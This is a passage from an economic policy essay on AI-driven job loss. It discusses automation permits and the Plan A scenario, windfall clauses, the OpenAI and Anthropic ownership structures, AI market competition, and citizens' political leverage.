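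If employers cut pay instead of staff, the labour share falls while these job counts stay the same. But statisticians publish the labour share quarterly and later revise it, and it can also fall when profits boom and wages hold steady. That makes it a poor trigger for emergency income and a better one for sharing profits, which is how Dynan and colleagues would use the capital share. Anthropic lists participation, wages and the labour share as signals for governments to watch, but sets no threshold for any of them.

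All these rules depend on statistics that people trust and that arrive on time. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan push by two senators for better figures on AI and work. Even established statistics are vulnerable. The US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey. Two months earlier, President Trump had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A president who wanted to avoid paying for automatic support would have a much stronger reason to interfere. The support would be harder to block quietly if either of two indicators, from separate agencies, could trigger it.

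## Slowing automation and selling permits for it

Automatic payments help people after they lose their jobs to automation. A government could also slow automation by temporarily taxing the machines or by limiting the number that companies may build. That would give people longer to adjust, but everyone would wait longer for whatever the machines produce.

### Why a slower pace might be better

Most people choose a trade when they are young and can't easily choose again at 50. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. If machines take over the occupation evenly across 40 years, retirement can absorb all the lost jobs, provided young people train for something else. If the machines take ten years, about three-quarters of the workers lose their jobs before they would have retired.

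*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models this problem. Robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the pay gap between the two groups. Taxing robots narrows the gap but lowers output. In the model, the tax is worthwhile while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch to other work, are still in the labour force. After they retire, the best robot tax is zero, because young people can respond to low pay in routine jobs by learning other skills, and a tax that raised that pay would discourage them from doing so.

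This supports a temporary tax with a known end. Its implications for an intelligence explosion are less clear, because in the model young people can move into better jobs. If machines could do every job, new workers would have no better options than their parents. A robot tax also can't raise pay for work that employers no longer hire people to do. Growiec and colleagues report that taxing AI may become better than taxing ordinary capital once cognitive workers do worse than manual workers, which happens in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

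Another reason to go slowly is that some harm is permanent. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and that industries may be unable to abandon once they adopt it. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it gradually and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption.

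For example, suppose that using AI throughout the economy is worth 100 if it proves harmless and −300 if it does permanent damage, and that the chance of damage is one in five. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 20 on average. Suppose also that a two-year trial in a few industries would show whether AI is harmful, but would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. Waiting for the result is worth 72 on average, because society goes ahead only if the trial shows that AI is harmless. But if society could repair the damage, so that the bad outcome was worth −10 instead of −300, adopting at once would be worth 78 on average and would be better than waiting.

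So the argument depends on how much of the harm is permanent and on whether people learn something by waiting. Unemployment can do lasting harm, as the Danish workers who lost their jobs in plant closures still had a higher risk of death 20 years later. A complete pause would also produce much less evidence about jobs than gradual adoption.

### From a cap to a cheque

A government that wants to control the pace directly can sell permits to build machines:

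1. It decides how many robots and how much compute companies may add that year.
2. It auctions permits for that amount, and nobody may build without one.
3. Companies buy and sell the permits among themselves, so the permits end up with whoever can earn most from them.
4. The government pays out the auction revenue in equal amounts to all citizens.
5. The next year it raises the cap and holds another auction.

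Suppose a robot costs $50,000, including a normal return for its owner. The first robots do the most valuable work, so each one earns less as their number rises. With N robots in use, each earns 250 − 2N thousand dollars over its life. Without a cap, companies build 100 robots, at which point each earns the $50,000 it costs.

| Robots allowed | Each robot earns | Permit price | Permit revenue | Value lost because of the cap |
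|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 80 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $3.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 60 | $130,000 | $80,000 | $4.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 40 | $170,000 | $120,000 | $4.8 million | $3.6 million |

With a cap of 60, each robot earns $80,000 more than it costs, so companies bid the price of a permit up to nearly $80,000. Owners keep their normal return, and the public receives the extra profit that scarcity creates. The bidding separates this extra profit, or rent, from the normal return, which tax officials find very hard to do. This requires enough bidders, and probably a rule that unused permits expire, so that a rich company can't buy them up to keep rivals out.

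If the government gave the permits away, the robots' owners would keep the $4.8 million. Something like this happened after Europe began its carbon market in 2005. Power companies received most of their permits free but still charged customers for the permits' value.

The revenue comes from the robots' customers, so it isn't new wealth. In the example, a cap of 60 robots costs customers $6.4 million and returns $4.8 million to citizens. People who buy less than the average amount of what robots make can still gain overall. So can workers who compete with robots, since someone who does the work of one robot could charge up to $130,000 instead of $50,000.

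*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) also finds that competition between AI companies would erode the profits available for a basic income. But under a cap, competitors can't add machines without permits, so the machines' scarcity keeps them profitable, and the permit auction collects that profit. Growiec and colleagues consider permits equivalent to a capital tax that funds a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. As with a tax, a few people would still own the machines.

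### A cap or a tax when costs are uncertain

A tax of $80,000 per robot would have the same effect as a cap of 60 if the government knew what robots cost. In the next table, the government sets the tax or the cap before it learns the cost, which turns out to be lower or higher than the expected $50,000.

| Actual cost of a robot | Robots built under the tax | Tax revenue | Robots built under the cap | Permit price | Permit revenue |
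|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80 | $6.4 million | 60 | $120,000 | $7.2 million |
| $50,000 | 60 | $4.8 million | 60 | $80,000 | $4.8 million |
| $90,000 | 40 | $3.2 million | 60 | $40,000 | $2.4 million |

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the choice between a tax and a cap depends on whether a wrongly set tax or a wrongly set cap would do more damage. If each extra robot displaces one more worker and does no wider harm, a tax is better because it lets companies build more robots when they are cheap. A cap is safer if benefit offices, retraining courses or safety checks would break down once automation passed a certain pace.

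AI models get cheaper to run so quickly that a government would have to revise a fixed tax constantly. Under a rigid cap, however, permits can become extremely expensive. California's carbon market limits the price by offering companies extra permits at a set maximum, and a market for robot permits could do the same.

A cap on chips also doesn't limit how much work the chips can do. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes market-based incentives for AI companies to become more efficient, partly because the race for scale has shut out academics and smaller firms. Greater efficiency would save energy but undermine a cap meant to protect jobs. If a company halves the computation each task needs, the same chips can replace twice as many people. The government would then have to tighten the cap or also restrict better algorithms.

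### The economics of Plan A

The most detailed permit proposal is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters are led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* tells a story about a course of action called Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict. In the story, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. They also confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones and cap the production of robots and compute. Permit sales pay for a "Citizen's Dividend".

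The caps allow rapid growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, describe growth limited to about one doubling a year. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, production of robots and compute may grow fourfold a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The economy grows by 50% in 2032 and then by more than 80% a year until the end of the decade. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

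These numbers depend on strong assumptions. According to Windfall Trust, AI soon replaces human researchers in the model, and work that people want other people to do has almost no economic weight. AI and robots must also be able to run the whole supply chain for chips and robots, so that no weak links remain to limit output. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, the total gain in Jones and Tonetti's model would be limited to a factor of about 3.6. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, according to a footnote.

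Published figures for the dividend differ. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives $45,000 a year for 2032. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, says it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, in which two of the scenario's authors appear, advertises a dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040.

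The $45,000 dividend is consistent with the permit figures. If companies bought 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, the auction would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million Americans, before counting any permits for compute. The $1.6 million dividend is much harder to explain. If output per person were $100,000 in 2031 and grew by 50% in 2032 and 85% in each of the next three years, it would reach about $950,000 in 2035, which is less than the dividend.

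Astral Codex Ten explains that the figures are adjusted for extreme deflation and that the dividend rises with the amount of compute. So the $1.6 million is probably meant to show what the money would buy at older prices, which means little when some prices collapse and others, such as land prices, do not. Citizens' share of output would be more informative, and in 2032 it would be around 30% on these assumptions, if the $45,000 figure is right.

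### Would the permits raise enough?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that output will grow by 50% in 2032. Krier thinks the model moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of how companies work. Google would have to pay for permits, but many people who don't sell AI share this doubt. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan and forecasts growth of 30–60% a year. Windfall Trust cites a calibration by Tom Cunningham and colleagues in which AI's contribution to research is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though growing.

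Krier also doubts that data-centre permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state. This follows from the first doubt, because permits have value only if companies want to build more than the cap allows. Suppose each robot in the earlier example earned $40,000 less. With a cap of 60, that would cut its earnings by 31% but halve the permit price. If each robot earned $80,000 less, permits would be worth nothing.

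If Krier is right about growth, a cap therefore sacrifices little of it, but also raises little money. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls the growth forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive slower growth. The limits on AI might survive, but the dividend would shrink drastically. A government should have another source of income for people who lose their jobs before permits become valuable. *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts a large shock to employment in 2031, a year before the robot cap begins.

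To handle their disagreement about speed, sceptics and worriers could settle now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz quotes this suggestion from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Sceptics could accept such triggers because they expect them never to be reached. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have ignored many earlier warning signs. An unemployment trigger would also have the same faults as the triggers that start benefit payments.

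### Who sets the cap

Krier's other main complaint is that the plan would centralize authority, letting a small elite decide which research to allow and create "state-administered scarcity rents". The AI Futures Project's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, rejects the charge of central planning and says the plan leaves more time for trial and error. In a comment, one of its authors adds that tradable permits seem the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate robots and compute.

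The market would decide which companies got the permits, but officials would decide how many to sell and what counted as a robot. The cap is meant to create scarcity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives almost no detail on how governments would decide which uses of compute to permit. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the concern that the size of the cap would become a party issue in the US, with Democrats wanting a low one to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. Citizens who lived on the dividend would also have a stake in the cap's size. In the example, permit revenue is highest with a cap of 50 robots, so voters who cared only about their dividend would choose that number whatever the effect on workers.

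Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a US president couldn't impose all this alone. Congress controls legislation and spending, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and courts would hear the companies' claims. A cap passed by Congress would have a stronger legal basis, but passing it might take years. Some companies might not oppose it, since Anthropic accepts a slowdown in its framework if the same rules apply to every company.

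### What slowing down costs

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by the research organisation RAND, gives a rough idea of how much growth could be lost to restrictions. It compares a world of AI agents with one in which AI remains a tool. With agents, growth is on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher, and by 2045 output is about 3.6 times as large. The simulations assume that companies deploy AI successfully and without large transition costs, but avoiding those costs is the main reason to slow down. On the logarithmic measure, giving up this growth would reduce welfare greatly if everyone had shared it, but only slightly if a few owners had kept it all.

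Lost income could greatly understate the harm from delay. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI would otherwise have cured it completely, a two-year delay could lead to up to 20 million more deaths. Permit auctions could make this worse, because an advertising company may outbid a medical laboratory for compute. Reserving some permits for medical research would help. Astral Codex Ten argues that the plan would still bring a cancer cure by 2035, and that the alternative is an uncontrolled superintelligence, which could kill everyone.

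Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI views Plan A more favourably and, according to Windfall Trust, calls it the most accelerationist plan that anyone has spelled out in detail. The economy would grow by 80% a year under the plan, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". But growth that fast would not give most workers the time to adjust that Guerreiro and colleagues have in mind. By 2036–37, 8% of Americans would be in work, and people who had expected to work until 2050 would depend on the dividend.

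Fast growth also makes cheating attractive. A company that hid one robot from inspectors in 2032 would save $200,000. Companies might also assemble AI systems from consumer electronics, which the main cap doesn't cover. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware nearly doubled from its current level, the plan might require permits for that hardware or require it to use chips that can't train AI.

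The temptation would be even stronger for countries. If two economies started equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the research on explosive growth, warns that a broken agreement could be worse than none, because companies would have accumulated far more compute for a sudden race. Plan A responds that each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. Plan A estimates only a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

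## Company promises, company ownership and competition law

A cap on robots needs a legislative majority, and Plan A also needs an agreement between rival governments. A company can promise to share its profits without either. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large.

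### The windfall clause

The clause measures a company's profit against gross world product, the combined output of all countries, so that general economic growth does not turn an ordinary profit into a windfall. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustration, a company gives away none of its profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, as with income tax, so earning more never leaves a company with less.

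World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company that earned 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion and $240 billion on the remaining $1,200 billion, for a total of about $251 billion.

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Share of profit | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $72 billion | 0.06% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
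| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | 0.8% | $0.60 |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% | $31 |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% | $265 |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | 34% | $996 |

The first row matches Apple's share of world output in 2018, when it was the most profitable technology company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its profit is about $7 billion a year, which would have to grow roughly 16-fold before Anthropic owed anything. The clause insures against one company capturing a large part of the world economy and does almost nothing in milder cases.

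Signing costs a company little while a windfall looks unlikely. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. The standard discounting formula gives about $1.1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either amount. In return, the company might gain goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection from governments that would otherwise tax it heavily or seize it.

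*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives companies another reason to sign a windfall clause. It models companies racing to build transformative AI, each tempted to neglect safety in order to win. If the winner must share its profits, losing is less bad, so every company can be more careful. In the model, companies often gain by signing, and none wants to leave the agreement during the race.

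But the expected cost of signing rises as the windfall gets closer. If the same payments had a one-in-five chance of starting in ten years, the expected cost today would be about $410 billion. A leading AI company that expects an intelligence explosion would therefore be making an enormous gift by signing. This is a good reason to ask for signatures early, and perhaps explains why the large laboratories have not signed O'Keefe and colleagues' clause.

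The promise's rising expected cost also weakens the legal argument for it. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, let directors give to charity if the gift is reasonable and plausibly helps the company. They use the limit on tax deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier that year, but the options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. This defence is persuasive when a promise has a 1% chance of costing anything, but much less so if the directors already expect to pay.

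### Would the promise hold?

The clause would be a contract between the company and an organisation that distributes the money, so that organisation could sue if the company didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues want small payments to begin well before the windfall, partly because a company that has already paid for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. The clause would be hardest to enforce after one company has won the race. That company would save hundreds of billions of dollars a year by escaping the clause, and it could spend a fraction of the savings on lawyers and lobbying. The result that no company wants to leave during the race does not cover this case.

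A company might also move profits into a subsidiary that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by applying the clause to all affiliated companies and combining their accounts. But a company could still avoid paying by spending its income on research, because accounting rules treat most research spending as an immediate cost. An AI company could put every dollar into training its next model, double in size each year and report no profit. During an intelligence explosion, this may be its best strategy even without a clause to avoid.

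Tying the payment to the company's market value would account for such growth. O'Keefe and colleagues call this especially promising because managers cannot easily push down the share price without upsetting shareholders. The company could then owe money in a year when it made none, but paying in new shares would avoid a cash shortage.

A company could also reduce what it owes by splitting up, because the pledge's rates rise with profits. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion. If ten independent companies shared that profit equally, they would together owe about $96 billion, a twentieth as much. An antitrust authority that broke up such a company could eliminate most of the pledged money.

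### From OpenAI's profit cap to a foundation's stake

OpenAI once made a promise much stricter than the windfall clause. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 that could take outside investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the investors' caps belonged to the non-profit. In 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise it from 100 times to about 620 times in ten years.

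OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors received ordinary shares, with no upper limit on their returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

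To see what changed, suppose that investors put in 10 under a 100-fold cap, and ignore the extra shares.

| Total the company eventually pays out | Foundation's part under the cap | Foundation's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

Compared with the cap, the stake is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if OpenAI succeeds beyond anything in business history. The cap was meant for that second case, so the restructuring removed most of the protection it offered there. The extra shares would narrow the gap, but OpenAI has not disclosed by how much.

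The OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI had planned in December 2024 to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The attorneys general also required the directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. They can enforce this requirement, but it does not cover wages, prices or the division of profits.

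The OpenAI Foundation decides how to spend its money, and its first plan was to commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Workers who lose their jobs to OpenAI's models have no claim on the Foundation's money. The Foundation's control of the company is also not very independent, because almost the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring.

OpenAI may soon have public shareholders. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that in June 2026 the company confidentially filed for a listing but had not decided on a date. New shareholders could not choose the directors while the Foundation keeps that right, but every sale of new shares shrinks the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI increased the number of shares by a tenth, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall to under 24%.

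### Anthropic's trust, founders and fund

Anthropic has already listed, selling shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its safeguard is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

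The Trust's power has grown. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it would choose one of five directors at first and three later. It now chooses a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But the founders also received a special share of their own in the listing. The table draws on that filing and on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

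| Share class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | The seven founders jointly | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors | No |
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% on those matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
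| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

This protects Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders very well, but it is less clear whether it protects the Trust from those leaders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written just before the listing, found no such power in the company's charter but noted that the unpublished agreement governing the Trust presumably contains one. Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the Trust would then matter much more.

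Even fully independent trustees could not order a payment themselves, but they could replace directors who refused to share Anthropic's gains. Mowshowitz sees the trustees as better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. One of the four current trustees is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, so they have some economic expertise.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a windfall clause is its Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, plus another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, if the board agrees. If these 50% rises compound, a tenfold rise would bring the total to as much as 15%. Because the pledge follows the share price, Anthropic cannot avoid it by reinvesting its profits. The paper mentions large donations and direct payments to particular groups as possible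 uses, for example to address disruption to workers.

At the listing price, the first 5% was worth about $70 billion. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would add roughly $110 billion. The total, about 12% of the company, would be one of the largest acts of philanthropy in history, but less than 2% of the $10.9 trillion that AI would add to US output in 2030 alone in Anthropic's own extreme scenario.

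Windfall Trust had suggested judging Anthropic by whether it gave shares to the public when it listed on the stock market, and the fund only partly meets that test. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and its board decides on any additions, so nobody outside the company can demand the money.

### What these structures can compel

A public benefit corporation has more freedom to be generous than an ordinary company, but few people can force it to be. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors are not liable if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made a choice that a sensible person could have made.

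ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives an example of how the extra freedom could matter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. In a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other concerns. But the listed companies with this status, which include an eyewear company and an insurer, are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

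Some promises have already failed that test. OpenAI dropped its profit cap when it needed far more capital than it had expected. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause alone. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's listing documents, which describe most slowing down as a matter for the whole industry. Both companies had a reason, since a company held back by a promise may lose to one that never made it, but the same reason makes it unwise to rely on such promises for people's incomes.

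The non-profit's control of OpenAI lasted longer than the company's profit cap, probably because state officials could defend it in court. A government could protect company pledges in the same way by making a public body the recipient and requiring that body's consent to any change. Such a pledge would be close to a tax, although a company might still accept it voluntarily in exchange for something it wanted.

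### How market power divides the gains

Pledges and profit taxes redistribute money that customers have already paid. If AI companies compete instead, customers keep more of it. Suppose a unit of AI service costs 20 to provide, users would take 100 units if it were free, and each price increase of 1 reduces sales by one unit. Users gain the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay for it. The last column assumes that the poorer half of the population buys 10% of the AI, owns no shares in the company and receives half of any public revenue.

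| Arrangement | Price | Users' gain | Owners' profit | Public revenue | Gain of the poorer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| Monopoly | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 80 |
| Monopoly that pledges 10% of profit | 60 | 800 | 1,440 | 160 | 160 |
| Monopoly with a 50% profit tax | 60 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 480 |
| Competition with a tax of 10 per unit | 30 | 2,450 | 0 | 700 | 595 |

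Competition produces the largest total benefit because a monopolist's price excludes customers who would have paid more than the service costs to provide. Competition also does more for the poorer half than a monopolist that pledges 10% of its profit, which is about what the windfall clause would require of a company earning 2% of world output. The monopolist would have to share 30% of its profit to benefit the poorer half as much as competition does, or 75% if the poorer half bought a quarter of the AI.

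A monopoly with a heavy profit tax can do better for the poorer half than competition alone, because the government divides the revenue equally while low prices mostly benefit people who buy a lot. In this case, competition removes profits that would have been widely shared. Taxing the sales of competing companies, as in the last row, is better still. A government that can tax a monopolist can usually do this too, and it loses less of the value. When the buyers are businesses, a sales tax has the faults of a token tax, so a general consumption tax would be better. With either tax, only people who rely on voluntary pledges have a good reason to want large AI profits.

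Workers replaced by AI may see this differently, because cheaper AI lowers their pay further, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. They would need some of the revenue described in the last row of the table.

### Forces towards concentration and against it

The example leaves out the cost of training, which a company must pay before it sells anything. Suppose training costs 1,000. A monopolist earns 1,600 from sales and keeps 600. If a second company entered and each chose how much to sell given the other's sales, the price would fall to about 47 and each would earn about 711, too little to pay for training. The second company therefore stays out, and the market is a natural monopoly. If training cost 500, both companies could cover it.

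Concentration in the AI market depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* reports that the leading companies almost tripled their spending on training compute each year, and that training a single model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if the trend continued. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few newcomers could sign contracts that large.

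A company with a popular product can strengthen its lead by learning from user data where the product fails. Automated research could strengthen that lead much more. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. If research ran ten times faster than now, a company three months behind would be missing two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

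In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra find fierce competition between the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. They worry mainly that the market could tip towards one company, and that companies could use control of one stage of production, such as cloud computing, to gain an advantage at another. Google illustrates the second worry, because it supplies Anthropic with compute, owns part of it and sells a competing model.

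So far, rivals have kept up. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing and links it partly to unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Customers can switch models easily, which limits what any company can charge. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further, and ABC News reports that Chinese ones are adding to the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI.

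Followers also benefit from falling training costs. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* cites an estimate that better algorithms make training 2.5 times more efficient each year, so a developer can match the leader's three-year-old model with about a sixteenth of the compute. Whether this keeps prices down depends on how many customers need the very best model. Someone who wants help with a tax return may not need it, but a drug company racing for a patent probably does.

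Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what could happen if one or two AI companies got far ahead of their competitors. AI is an input to almost every industry, and a company can sell it worldwide from one place, so its market power would have no natural limit. Governments that are desperate for growth and fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then use their advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries, which Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". They could also punish a country or firm by cutting off its access to AI.

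Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but disastrous, and sees competition policy as a critical tool against it, partly because economic concentration would bring political power. Carvalho acknowledges that the argument depends on it remaining hard for rivals to catch up with the leading companies. The argument supports preventing concentration early more strongly than reversing it later, since a government that depended on a company for its economy and defence would find it very hard to break that company up.

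### Antitrust, access, price control and public AI

Antitrust law can block mergers, ban practices that exclude rivals, or break up a company. Its main weakness here is that it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025. The judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI had begun to change the market. Reviewing mergers and partnerships before they take effect is faster, and seems more useful when technology changes this quickly. Breaking up an AI laboratory could also make companies duplicate training costs and race harder. Antitrust law may also stop rivals from agreeing to slow AI development, unless legislators make an exception.

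Access rules require a dominant company to deal with others on fair terms, without breaking it up. An AI company might have to sell its best model to competitors at the same price it charges its own products, and give notice before cutting anyone off. This would address Carvalho's worry about punishment. The best historical evidence comes from 1956, when the US telephone monopoly Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but none in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out. Access to a model would likewise help rivals little if its owner also controlled the chips or customers they needed.

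For a natural monopoly, such as a water company, governments often regulate the price. A regulator typically allows revenue equal to

running costs + depreciation + r · K

where K is the value of the company's equipment and r is a normal return. In the example with training costs of 1,000, the lowest price that covers everything is about 36. Users would gain roughly 2,050 instead of the 800 they get from a monopolist, with no wasteful second model.

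That price is hard to keep correct. If running costs keep falling tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a price that just covered them today would be 10,000 times too high after four years. British regulators usually set utility prices for about five years at a time. The formula also encourages a company to buy more equipment than it needs, because the company earns a return on all of it. Price regulation suits data centres and electricity networks better than it suits models, at least until progress slows.

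A government can also provide AI itself. If a public service sold equally good AI at 30, a private monopolist in the example could not charge 60. Matching the leading models would require spending on the scale of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says has raised $141 billion. A more modest public service is already feasible. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, and a government could run the best open-weight models on its own computers for a small fraction of the cost of developing them.

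Such a service would not limit the price of the most advanced AI, but it could guarantee everyone a tutor, a basic medical adviser and help with official forms, even if a private company withdrew. People who had lost their wages would still need money for rent and food.

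## Whether citizens keep political power when their labour is not needed

Citizens whose labour is not needed would depend on the government to keep paying for their rent and food, whether it raised the money through taxes, public shares or permit auctions. Governments today have practical reasons to look after their people, since they need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out decisions and soldiers to follow orders. If machines replaced them all, citizens could still vote for a government that promised them a third of national income, but they would have fewer ways to make that government, or a later one, keep the promise.

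Citizens who receive money in place of wages have to trust the people who control the machines and the state to keep paying them. This is a commitment problem, like the one that makes investors doubt a government's promise never to repeat a wealth levy.

### Why elites gave workers the vote

In 1831, the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced a bill to widen the vote. He opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why a ruling elite would give power to the poor, who would then tax the elite, when it could have kept power and paid them off. They argue that the poor would not have believed the payments would continue once the threat of revolution had passed.

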